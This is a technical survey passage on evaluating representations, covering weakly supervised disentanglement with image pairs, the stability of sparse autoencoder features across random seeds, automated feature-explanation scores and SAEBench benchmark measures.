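Two nearby frames of a video provide more information than two unrelated images, because most factors stay the same and a few change. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, used such pairs both to train models and to choose among them, without labels for which factors changed or how many.

Training on pairs of images can provably avoid the impossibility theorem if the factors are continuous, the map from factors to images is smooth and invertible, and the number of changed factors is known. Every factor must also have some chance of being the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Under these conditions, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs must have latent dimensions that match the true factors, apart from their order and scale.

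Their main method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors changed in each pair:

1. Encode both images, and for each latent dimension compute the KL divergence between the two bell curves.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest of these values.
3. Treat every dimension below the threshold as unchanged, and give both images the average of their two curves in that dimension.
4. Decode both images and add up the two reconstruction errors.

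If the differences are 4.0, 0.1, 0.3, 2.6 and 0.2, the threshold is 2.05. The method keeps the first and fourth dimensions separate and averages the other three. The sum in step 4 is the weakly supervised reconstruction loss. If a dimension mixes a factor that changed with one that didn't, averaging can destroy information about the change, which raises the loss. An ordinary reconstruction error doesn't penalise mixing in this way.

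The researchers trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five datasets, with six values of β and ten seeds per setting, and compared them with 9,000 VAEs trained on single images. They made each pair by changing a known set of factors, but didn't tell the adaptive methods which factors had changed. The table shows median DCI scores when the number of changed factors varied from pair to pair.

| Dataset | Best method trained on single images | Ada-GVAE |
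|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The weakly supervised loss correlated consistently with the labelled metrics, unlike the training losses of VAEs that see single images. It also predicted performance on four kinds of downstream task:

- **Factor prediction.** A lower loss generally went with higher accuracy, for logistic regression and boosted trees and for training sets of 10 to 10,000 images.
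- **Shifted data.** The researchers fixed one factor in the training set, for example by using only red objects, and gave it every other value in the test set. Both the loss and the labelled metrics correlated with accuracy on the test set.
- **Fairness.** The loss correlated with unfairness as strongly as the labelled metrics did, without access to the sensitive factor.
- **Matrix puzzles.** On Shapes3D, a low loss went with high accuracy when the reasoning networks had seen few puzzles. The advantage disappeared with more training, as in the 2019 study.

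These are the best results for any selection rule that needs no factor labels, but this rule needs suitable pairs. The artificial pairs came from the process the theory assumes. In a real video, lighting, camera angle and several objects may change at once. Ada-GVAE assumes that at least one factor stays the same, and when Locatello and colleagues changed more factors per pair, its advantage over an ordinary beta-VAE shrank.

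A low loss also means the latent vector retains a lot of information about the images, which by itself makes factors easier to predict. The link with factor prediction is therefore weak evidence about disentanglement. The link with fairness is harder to explain this way, because a more informative representation would also give a classifier more access to the sensitive factor.

### The same accuracy from a rotated representation

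The rotated model from the discussion of training losses shows how much the result of a task test depends on the learner. The model again encodes a sprite's size a and position b as u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2. The task is to tell large sprites (a > 0) from small ones.

With the original representation, a linear classifier puts a weight of 1 on a and 0 on b. Since a = (u − v)/√2, a classifier with weights of 0.71 on u and −0.71 on v makes the same predictions from the rotated representation. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in both cases. Every linear classifier on the original representation has a counterpart like this, so training on the same images leads to the same predictions. The two representations therefore have the same accuracy at every training set size, and a test of sample efficiency cannot distinguish them.

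A decision tree does distinguish the two representations, because each split uses only one dimension. On the original representation, a single split at a = 0 classifies every sprite correctly. On the rotated one, the best single split, at u = 0 or v = 0, classifies 75% of them correctly. A larger tree can approximate the diagonal boundary with many small steps, but it needs more data to place them.

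The same single-split tree shows why the other tests respond to rotation:

| Test with a single-split tree | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy after training only on sprites with b = 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unfairness with respect to position | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, size alone determines u during training, so a split on u works perfectly until position starts to vary. A linear classifier would pass this test too, since the penalty on squared weights makes it weight u and v equally and so depend on size alone. In the third row, the tree classifies a sprite as large whenever a + b > 0, which becomes more likely as the sprite moves to the right.

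Duan et al., Holtz et al. and Locatello et al. all used boosted trees to measure fairness, and the shifted-data test used them too. Part of the correlation between these tests and disentanglement therefore comes from using a learner that works best when each factor has its own dimension. This makes trees a sensible choice for a proxy, but it also means the results may not hold for a linear classifier or a large network.

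The weakly supervised loss detects some rotations and misses others. If only position changes between two images, a 20-degree rotation causes one of the dimensions u and v to change much more than the other. The method wrongly averages the one that changed less, and the loss rises. With a 45-degree rotation, u and v change equally. If the latent vector also has dimensions that didn't change, the changes in u and v both exceed the threshold, so the method averages neither and the loss stays the same. If the number of changed factors were known, as the theorem assumes, the method would have to average one of the two and would detect the rotation.

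Real entangled models may mix factors in more complicated ways than a rotation, and a linear classifier would often do worse on them. A poor result on a linear task can therefore count against a representation, but a good result shows only that the classifier can recover the information by combining dimensions. Similarly, if a linear probe reads a concept from many SAE features at once, its success doesn't show that any one feature tracks the concept.

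### Testing structure directly

More recent work with large pretrained models moves away from task accuracy as the sole measure. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, tested seven families of image model and eight speech models. They measured four properties:

- Informativeness is how accurately a small probe, a shallow network trained on the frozen vectors, predicts a factor such as an image's average hue. This is the equivalent of a downstream task.
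- Equivariance is how predictably the vector changes when someone edits the input, for example by shifting the hue.
- Invariance is how little the vector changes under an edit such as image compression.
- Disentanglement is how little the error in predicting one factor changes when someone edits another.

Nobody needs to label these factors by hand, because software can calculate the hue, saturation and brightness of any photograph, and the researchers set the size of each edit. They can therefore use the method on natural images, but only for factors that someone can compute and edit.

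Models that did similarly well on one property often differed on the others. DINO is a vision model that learns without labels, and its predictions of hue, saturation and brightness each stayed stable when the other two changed. A vision transformer trained to classify photographs and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of an image, did badly on most pairs of factors. For SimCLR, another model that learns without labels, shifting brightness made predictions of saturation much worse, but shifting saturation did little harm to predictions of brightness. Averaging over pairs of factors would hide this asymmetry.

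Some scores even moved in opposite directions. The speech models whose vectors best predicted speaking rate tended to do worse on the equivariance test for speeding up or slowing down the recording. Plachouras and colleagues suggest that vectors which form tight clusters by speaking rate may be less smooth between clusters. If so, choosing a model by its task accuracy could mean choosing one with less of another useful kind of structure.

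The choice of probe also affects the results. For the transformer trained to classify photographs, replacing a one-layer probe with a deeper one changed the error by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness. Much of the colour information was therefore present but not in a linear form, and a comparison using only one-layer probes would have underestimated it.

The disentanglement measure in this framework is looser than the definition behind UDR and the labelled metrics. Suppose a and b are now hue and brightness, and a model stores the rotated pair u and v. A probe that computes (u − v)/√2 recovers the hue, and its prediction doesn't change with brightness, because brightness moves u and v together. The rotated model therefore gets a perfect score, although neither of its dimensions tracks a single factor. The measure tests whether a probe can separate the factors, which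 is enough for many applications, but a high score doesn't show that someone who inspects one dimension at a time will find a factor there.

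## Do features of language models recur across seeds?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, but its inputs are the internal numbers of another network. As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the whole vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

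z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per SAE feature, and the function σ sets most of these entries to zero. There are many more features than activations in h, for example 8,192 features for 512 activations. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, usually with length 1, and z_i is its coefficient in the reconstruction ĥ. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and penalizes the sum of the rest during training, whereas a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries.

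The dSprites images were generated from five known factors, but a language model learns its concepts from text, and researchers don't know how many there are or whether each one occupies a single direction. Some researchers hope that SAEs will eventually list them all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this assumes there is a single correct list. They tested the assumption by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds and comparing the features. UDR applies the same idea to latent dimensions.

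### More features than dimensions

The features of two SAEs are directions in the same activation space, so researchers can compare the weights directly. UDR has to compare how latent dimensions respond to the same images, because the dimensions of two VAEs have no common space.

Sparsity also makes SAEs favour certain axes. Suppose a model uses direction a for cats and direction b for invoices, and no text mentions both. With features along a and b, each input needs one active feature. With features along u and v, the 45-degree rotation from the earlier examples, each input needs both, since a = (u − v)/√2. Even if negative activations were allowed, the sum of their absolute values would rise from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a and b, much as the diagonal posterior favours certain axes in a VAE.

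But with a long list of features, one activation vector may have several sparse descriptions, because thousands of directions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 512 dimensions. If two sets of k features add up to the same vector, subtracting one sum from the other gives a combination of up to 2k directions that equals zero. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions have such a combination, so once 2k exceeds d, some vectors can have two equally sparse descriptions. For d = 512, this happens when k exceeds 256.

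Two SAEs can also learn different features because their dictionaries are too small. If a model has a million concepts and each SAE has room for 30,000, two runs may learn different, equally real subsets.

Chance agreement is less of a problem than it was for small VAEs, because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among 8,192 random directions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with it.

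### Matching two lists of features

The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To compare two SAEs, researchers compute it for every pair of features, one from each SAE, and then summarise the table. Suppose each SAE has two features:

| | Feature 1 of SAE B | Feature 2 of SAE B |
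|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of SAE A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 of SAE A | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The mean maximum cosine averages the best match for each feature of A, which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Both matches use the same feature of B, so the score doesn't reflect that B's second feature has no close match in A. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, here 0.9 + 0.3 rather than 0.2 + 0.8, and the mean is 0.6.

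For real SAEs the two methods usually agree. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same partner under both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the sets of features that each method counted as matched.

Most studies count a match when the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose apply the threshold to the encoder weights as well as the decoder directions, and require both to pair the feature with the same partner. They call the features that pass "shared" and the rest "orphans".

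A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard, since it allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. The rotated direction u has a cosine of 0.707 with a, and v has the same cosine with b, so a pair of features and its 45-degree rotation would count as two matches. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features would fail, with a cosine of 0.58 with each. But Paulo and Belrose found two clear groups of pairs, one with high similarity and one with low, so borderline cases probably don't dominate the counts.

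### Shares from 1% to 64%

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs from different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

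The share of features that recurred across seeds fell with more features and with a higher k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, this share was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found that over 90% of features were shared.

Later studies of TopK SAEs report very different shares of features that recur across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m, with 8,192 features and a billion tokens. At k = 64, 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used the same layer of the same model with 16,384 features and found that fewer than 2% were shared. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models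 with some weights removed, 1.1% to 3.9% of features in two seeds were each other's closest match with a cosine of at least 0.7.

The matching rule explains only part of the gap between the two Pythia-70m studies. Jedryszek and Crook used the strict rule, but under 10% of features had a match even when they considered only decoder directions. Training length could matter more. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A reported share of recurring features is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary size, k and the number of training tokens.

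The choice of k can also outweigh other factors. In the same experiment, 56% of features were stable at k = 128 but only 3% at k = 256, which is half of the model's 512 activation dimensions. Most features almost never fired at k = 256, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. The counting argument above may partly explain this, since a limit of 256 active features does little to single out one description.

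Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that SAEs learn the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with less data, reconstruction was close to the reference's. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, however, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was 2% at 5 million vectors, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

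Even these shares may be too high for independent seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Every SAE in it started from the same seed, which may partly explain why features match across the collection.

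### What the unstable features do

To measure how often individual features recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one SAE, they computed the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this fraction was at least 95%, and unstable if it was at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between.

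They then tested how much each group matters by setting features to zero. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions of the next token, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. This is good evidence that stable features carry most of the signal on average, but weaker evidence that any particular unstable feature is unimportant, because an average over all tokens hides a feature that matters only in rare texts.

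Features that don't recur across seeds may still describe something real. Suppose a language model stores a concept in a plane rather than along a line, such as an angle stored as its sine and cosine. One SAE could cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature has a close match. Yet both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane.

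The geometry of the GPT-2 features is consistent with this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the unstable features spread over 59% to 65% as many dimensions as the activation space has, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of the unstable group in one seed also accounted for most of the unstable group in other seeds. But a subspace with about 60% of the available dimensions can still contain many unrelated directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support a mechanism but don't prove that it produces every unstable feature.

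Their comparison of SAE designs shows that stability involves a tradeoff. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
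| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but capture the least variance. Choosing a design by agreement alone would therefore favour SAEs that explain less of the activations, much as UDR favours VAEs that find few factors. At equal explained variance, the JumpReLU SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE with 80 active features, though it uses slightly more active features.

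Seed agreement did pass one important control. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automated explanation scores could still be high for those SAEs, so seed agreement can reveal a problem that the scores may not reveal.

### Planted features

The masking test and the control with random weights don't show whether stable features are the true ones. Researchers can check that on artificial activations built from features they chose, which is the SAE counterpart of checking UDR on dSprites.

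Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, summing eight features for each vector. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. They found roughly the same plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. A single random direction in a plane has about the same chance of meeting the 0.7 cosine similarity threshold with a given one. The seeds disagreed on these features because the data did not determine which directions in the plane to choose.

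Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found a different cause. Their artificial vectors had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, with directions drawn at random. They varied the number of planted features and how unevenly the features occurred, which gave 16 settings, and trained three seeds of each method. In the table, recovery is the average cosine between planted and learned features after one-to-one matching, for features that all occur equally often:

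| Planted features | Multiple of the dimension | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

ConSDL, another method that Choi and colleagues developed, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the data did determine them. In their explanation, the encoder has to estimate all the feature activations in a single step, and the decoder learns its directions from these often poor estimates. ConSDL drops the encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for each input to find its activations.

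Across methods and settings, the rank correlation between seed agreement and recovery of the planted features was 0.88 for the directions and 0.98 for the activations, well above UDR's 0.54 on VAEs. But the SAE task was easier, because each data point is a method in one setting and recovery ranged from nearly perfect to nearly absent. The correlation shows that agreement can be used to tell apart settings that work and settings that fail. It doesn't show that agreement can be used to choose the best of several runs at one setting, or that individual features that recur are correct.

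UDR itself has been tested less convincingly on language-model activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* proposes an SAE that learns from the difference between the activation vectors of two texts. If two product descriptions differ in colour and material but not in shape, their activations should differ in only those two concepts. Under assumptions that include concepts being linear directions and changing in varied enough combinations, a solution with the right sparsity must recover the true concepts, up to order and scale, because mixing concepts would make the differences less sparse.

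To choose the learning rate and sparsity level, Joshi and colleagues trained five seeds per setting. They computed the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for each of the ten pairs of runs and used the median as the UDR score. They report that this score usually correlated with MCC. However, the MCC values they plot also seem to come from pairs of runs, not from a comparison with concept labels. If so, they are comparing the median of ten numbers with the mean of the same ten, which almost guarantees a correlation. They also plot the correlation for only two datasets, each with at most a few hundred word pairs.

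A separate experiment compared the learned concepts with labels, using word pairs with two correlated concepts, translation into French and translation into German. The new method had an MCC of 0.90, while ordinary SAEs scored between 0.50 and 0.58. This supports the training method, but it doesn't measure how well UDR predicts recovery.

### Increasing agreement

Jedryszek and Crook added a small L2 penalty on the weights to the training loss of TopK SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the share of active features that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The mean maximum cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

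The penalty also removed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 active at k = 40. The number of shared features may therefore have less than doubled, from about 328 (2% of 16,384) to about 595 (35% of 1,699). Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more even without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

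They also tested steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether the text changes as expected. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no usable explanation. If those counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0%.

ConSDL also increased agreement across seeds on real activations from two vision models and two language models. Its directions agreed 17.6% more than the average for six SAE designs, and its activations agreed 35.9% more. Real activations have no planted features to check against, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the features are correct.

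SAEs trained with different seeds can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

### Predicting recurrence from one SAE

Lim and colleagues looked for a substitute that takes less compute. They computed six statistics for each feature of a single SAE, such as how often it fires, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the feature was stable across seeds. They evaluated the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

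At k = 64, the six statistics together reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent, while some isolated features arise by chance from the starting weights.

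In a crowded region, a feature might match a nearby direction that represents something else, which could have made crowding a misleading predictor. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features respond to the same text. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This result also makes the loose 0.7 threshold less worrying, at least for these SAEs.

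A classifier trained on Pythia-70m did almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own features. After the researchers rescaled the statistics for GPT-2, it reached 0.772 there, against 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. So a user could train one SAE and estimate which of its features would recur, provided someone had already trained several seeds on another model. The task was made easier by leaving out features that recurred in only some of the seeds. The classifier also predicts only whether a feature will recur, and a recurring feature may not be a true one.

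### Failed searches or different descriptions

If true features exist and SAEs often miss them, better training should reduce disagreement between seeds. If several descriptions fit the same activations equally well, some disagreement will remain however well the SAEs are trained.

There is good evidence that some disagreement between seeds arises because SAEs miss features. Agreement rises with more training and with a better way of computing the activations, and in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, low agreement meant that the SAEs had missed features the data determined. Some orphans also have clear meanings. One that Paulo and Belrose list responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE has a different meaning. The second SAE seems to have missed that feature or spread it over several others.

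The evidence that several descriptions can fit equally well comes from the plane in the artificial data, the subspaces that recur in GPT-2, and the limits of extra training. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues shows that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features only if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same features. More data may therefore not be enough, because it can't break a tie between equally good solutions with different features.

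Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, favour the second explanation for networks that solve physics equations. They trained three SAE seeds on each network, each with 512 features for 128 activations. The average cosine between matched features was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of features passed the 0.7 threshold. They call the resulting feature lists different but "equally valid". They argue that removing a feature linked to a physical quantity, such as the position of a moving wave, changes the network's output in a limited region, and that the size of this region is stable even though the features aren't.

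But that stability is across seeds of the physics network, not across SAE seeds, so the experiment doesn't show that the three lists work equally well. The reported spreads in the region's size are also large, at 0.11 to 0.33 of the whole domain, although they include differences between physical quantities. Each SAE had between 77 and 141 active features for 128 activations, which is too many for sparse descriptions to be unique, so low agreement was likely whether or not the network has true features.

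Both explanations probably apply, in proportions that depend on the setting. Shares of 1% or 2% in SAEs with little training or too many active features are more likely to reflect poor training, because better settings raise them. Features that remain unstable after billions of tokens are more likely to reflect a real choice between descriptions. Researchers could test this directly by removing a group of unstable features from one SAE, then the corresponding group from another, and checking whether both removals have the same effect on the language model. Testing features one at a time would miss a match between groups.

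High agreement across seeds doesn't prove that features are correct, because different seeds can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The SAE can use one fewer active feature on "lion" by turning the first off whenever the second is on, but then the first no longer detects every word that begins with L. Researchers call this feature absorption. The sparsity constraint favors it in every run, so the faulty feature could recur across seeds and count as stable.

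## Explanation scores and practical tests for features of language models

Even a feature that recurs across random seeds needs a description before anyone can use it. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions and check them. They also test SAEs on tasks with known answers, such as sorting texts by topic, and on artificial activations built from features chosen in advance.

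### Describing a feature and checking the description

A person who studies a feature by hand reads texts that activate it, guesses what it represents, and checks the guess on other texts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which language models do all of this:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the language model and its SAE, and record where each feature is active.
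2. Show an explainer model 40 snippets that activate the feature. Each snippet has 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a short description.
3. Give a scorer model the description and some new snippets, only some of which activate the feature. Measure how well it predicts which ones do.

Researchers usually carry out the third step in one of three ways:

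- **Simulation**, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the scorer predict the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.
- **Detection** has the scorer decide whether each whole snippet activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in each snippet, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right places.

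Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the words "They were forced to retreat". A scorer that predicts 0, 0, 2, 0 and 9 gets a simulation score of 0.98. One that predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3 gets only 0.09, because it predicts the highest activation on "forced" instead of "retreat". Detection would give both full credit, since both predict that the snippet activates the feature.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features this way would cost about $200. The descriptions depend on which snippets the explainer receives. Snippets with only the strongest activations tend to produce descriptions that are precise but too narrow, while snippets from the full range of activations may produce ones that are too vague.

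A low score can therefore mean that the description is bad, even if the feature is not. Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. For instance, one feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, makes the model write words about reputation, but has a detection score of only 0.6. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score:

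S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)]

Here z is the description, i is text that the model writes while researchers alter the feature, and g is text that it writes normally. The scorer assigns the probability p based on how well the description fits the text. If altering the feature raises the description's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention makes a model produce the same few words every time, and such text is easy to describe, so interventions should be compared only at equal strength.

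### What a high explanation score can hide

Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than their other scores do. But simulation is an automated score too, so this agreement doesn't show that people would find the descriptions accurate. A direct check would be to give people the same descriptions and snippets as the scorer and compare their answers with the scorer's.

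The test sets are also much easier than real use. A typical test contains equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, but most features are active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. A scorer that recognises 90% of the activating snippets and wrongly accepts 10% of the others has an accuracy of 0.9 on a balanced test. Among a million ordinary snippets, of which 100 activate the feature, it would pick out 90 correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. A description that is far too broad can therefore still score highly.

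Scorers may also use clues unrelated to the description. For example, if the software centres each snippet on the strongest activation, marks near the middle are more likely to be correct. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compared two scorers, one of them Llama 3.1 70B, with simple rules based on the centre of a snippet and on counts. Both scorers did worse than the rules at fuzzing on a set of 50 features.

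According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline are the main source of variation in explanation scores, so scores from different pipelines are hard to compare, even for the same SAE. The study's detection prompt tells the scorer to find the texts that have the feature, but then to answer 1 if a sentence is "correctly labeled", which would make more sense in a fuzzing test.

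### SAEs on random transformers

A language model with random weights has learned nothing from text, so a score that measures learned concepts should be low for its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on these versions of each model:

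- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random values in place of all its weights
- a model with random weights but the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which each occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so that a word looks different every time

They sampled 100 features per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write descriptions of them and to score those descriptions by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the test still partly distinguished them.

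This is probably because a random network still treats each word consistently, while the control removes that consistency. In a random network, the word "small" starts as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn that vector into another recognisable one. An SAE can then learn a feature for "small", and a model can easily describe that feature.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature, using the entropy of its activations over tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

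The examples also show how loosely a description can fit. One feature of a random model responded to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its description mentioned people or entities with authority over something. Another responded to "small", and its description was about adjectives of size. A test with random non-activating snippets would hardly penalise that description.

High explanation scores on random models are evidence against the score. Heap and colleagues say these results don't show that SAEs fail on trained models. The score can show that a feature has a pattern someone can describe, but not that the language model learned that pattern. Agreement between seeds did better on a similar control, since it fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights.

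### Eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected a broader set of tests. Most SAE designers had judged their work by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. SAEBench measures reconstruction by loss recovered, which compares the language model's prediction loss in three situations:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the loss with the original activations, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with all the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss. The other measures are:

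- **Explanation score:** the detection test described above.
- **Sparse probing:** choose the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then train a classifier on those features alone.
- **Absorption:** measure how often feature absorption, described in the previous section, affects the features for words' first letters.
- **RAVEL:** swap feature values between two words, such as Paris and Tokyo, to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language.
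- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** train a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, then remove the features for one and see whether the classifier improves on the other.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** remove the features linked to one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- **Unlearning:** suppress features linked to dangerous biology and check that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.

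Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and 20 to 1,000 active at a time. Reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably predict the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsity levels. It is trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its feature list alone, and again from longer parts, so general concepts tend to come first.

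For all the designs, larger SAEs generally had better reconstruction and explanation scores. But absorption got worse with size, only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for the rest. Someone who chose an SAE by those two scores would therefore tend to choose one with more absorption.

The language model can also cause a poor result. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on SCR disappeared on the small Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly, leaving little for even a good SAE to extract.

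### How repeatable the measures are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, which Chanin also worked on. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The minimum difference was 0.016 for the explanation score, 0.035 for probing with one feature, and 0.086 for SCR with 500 features removed.

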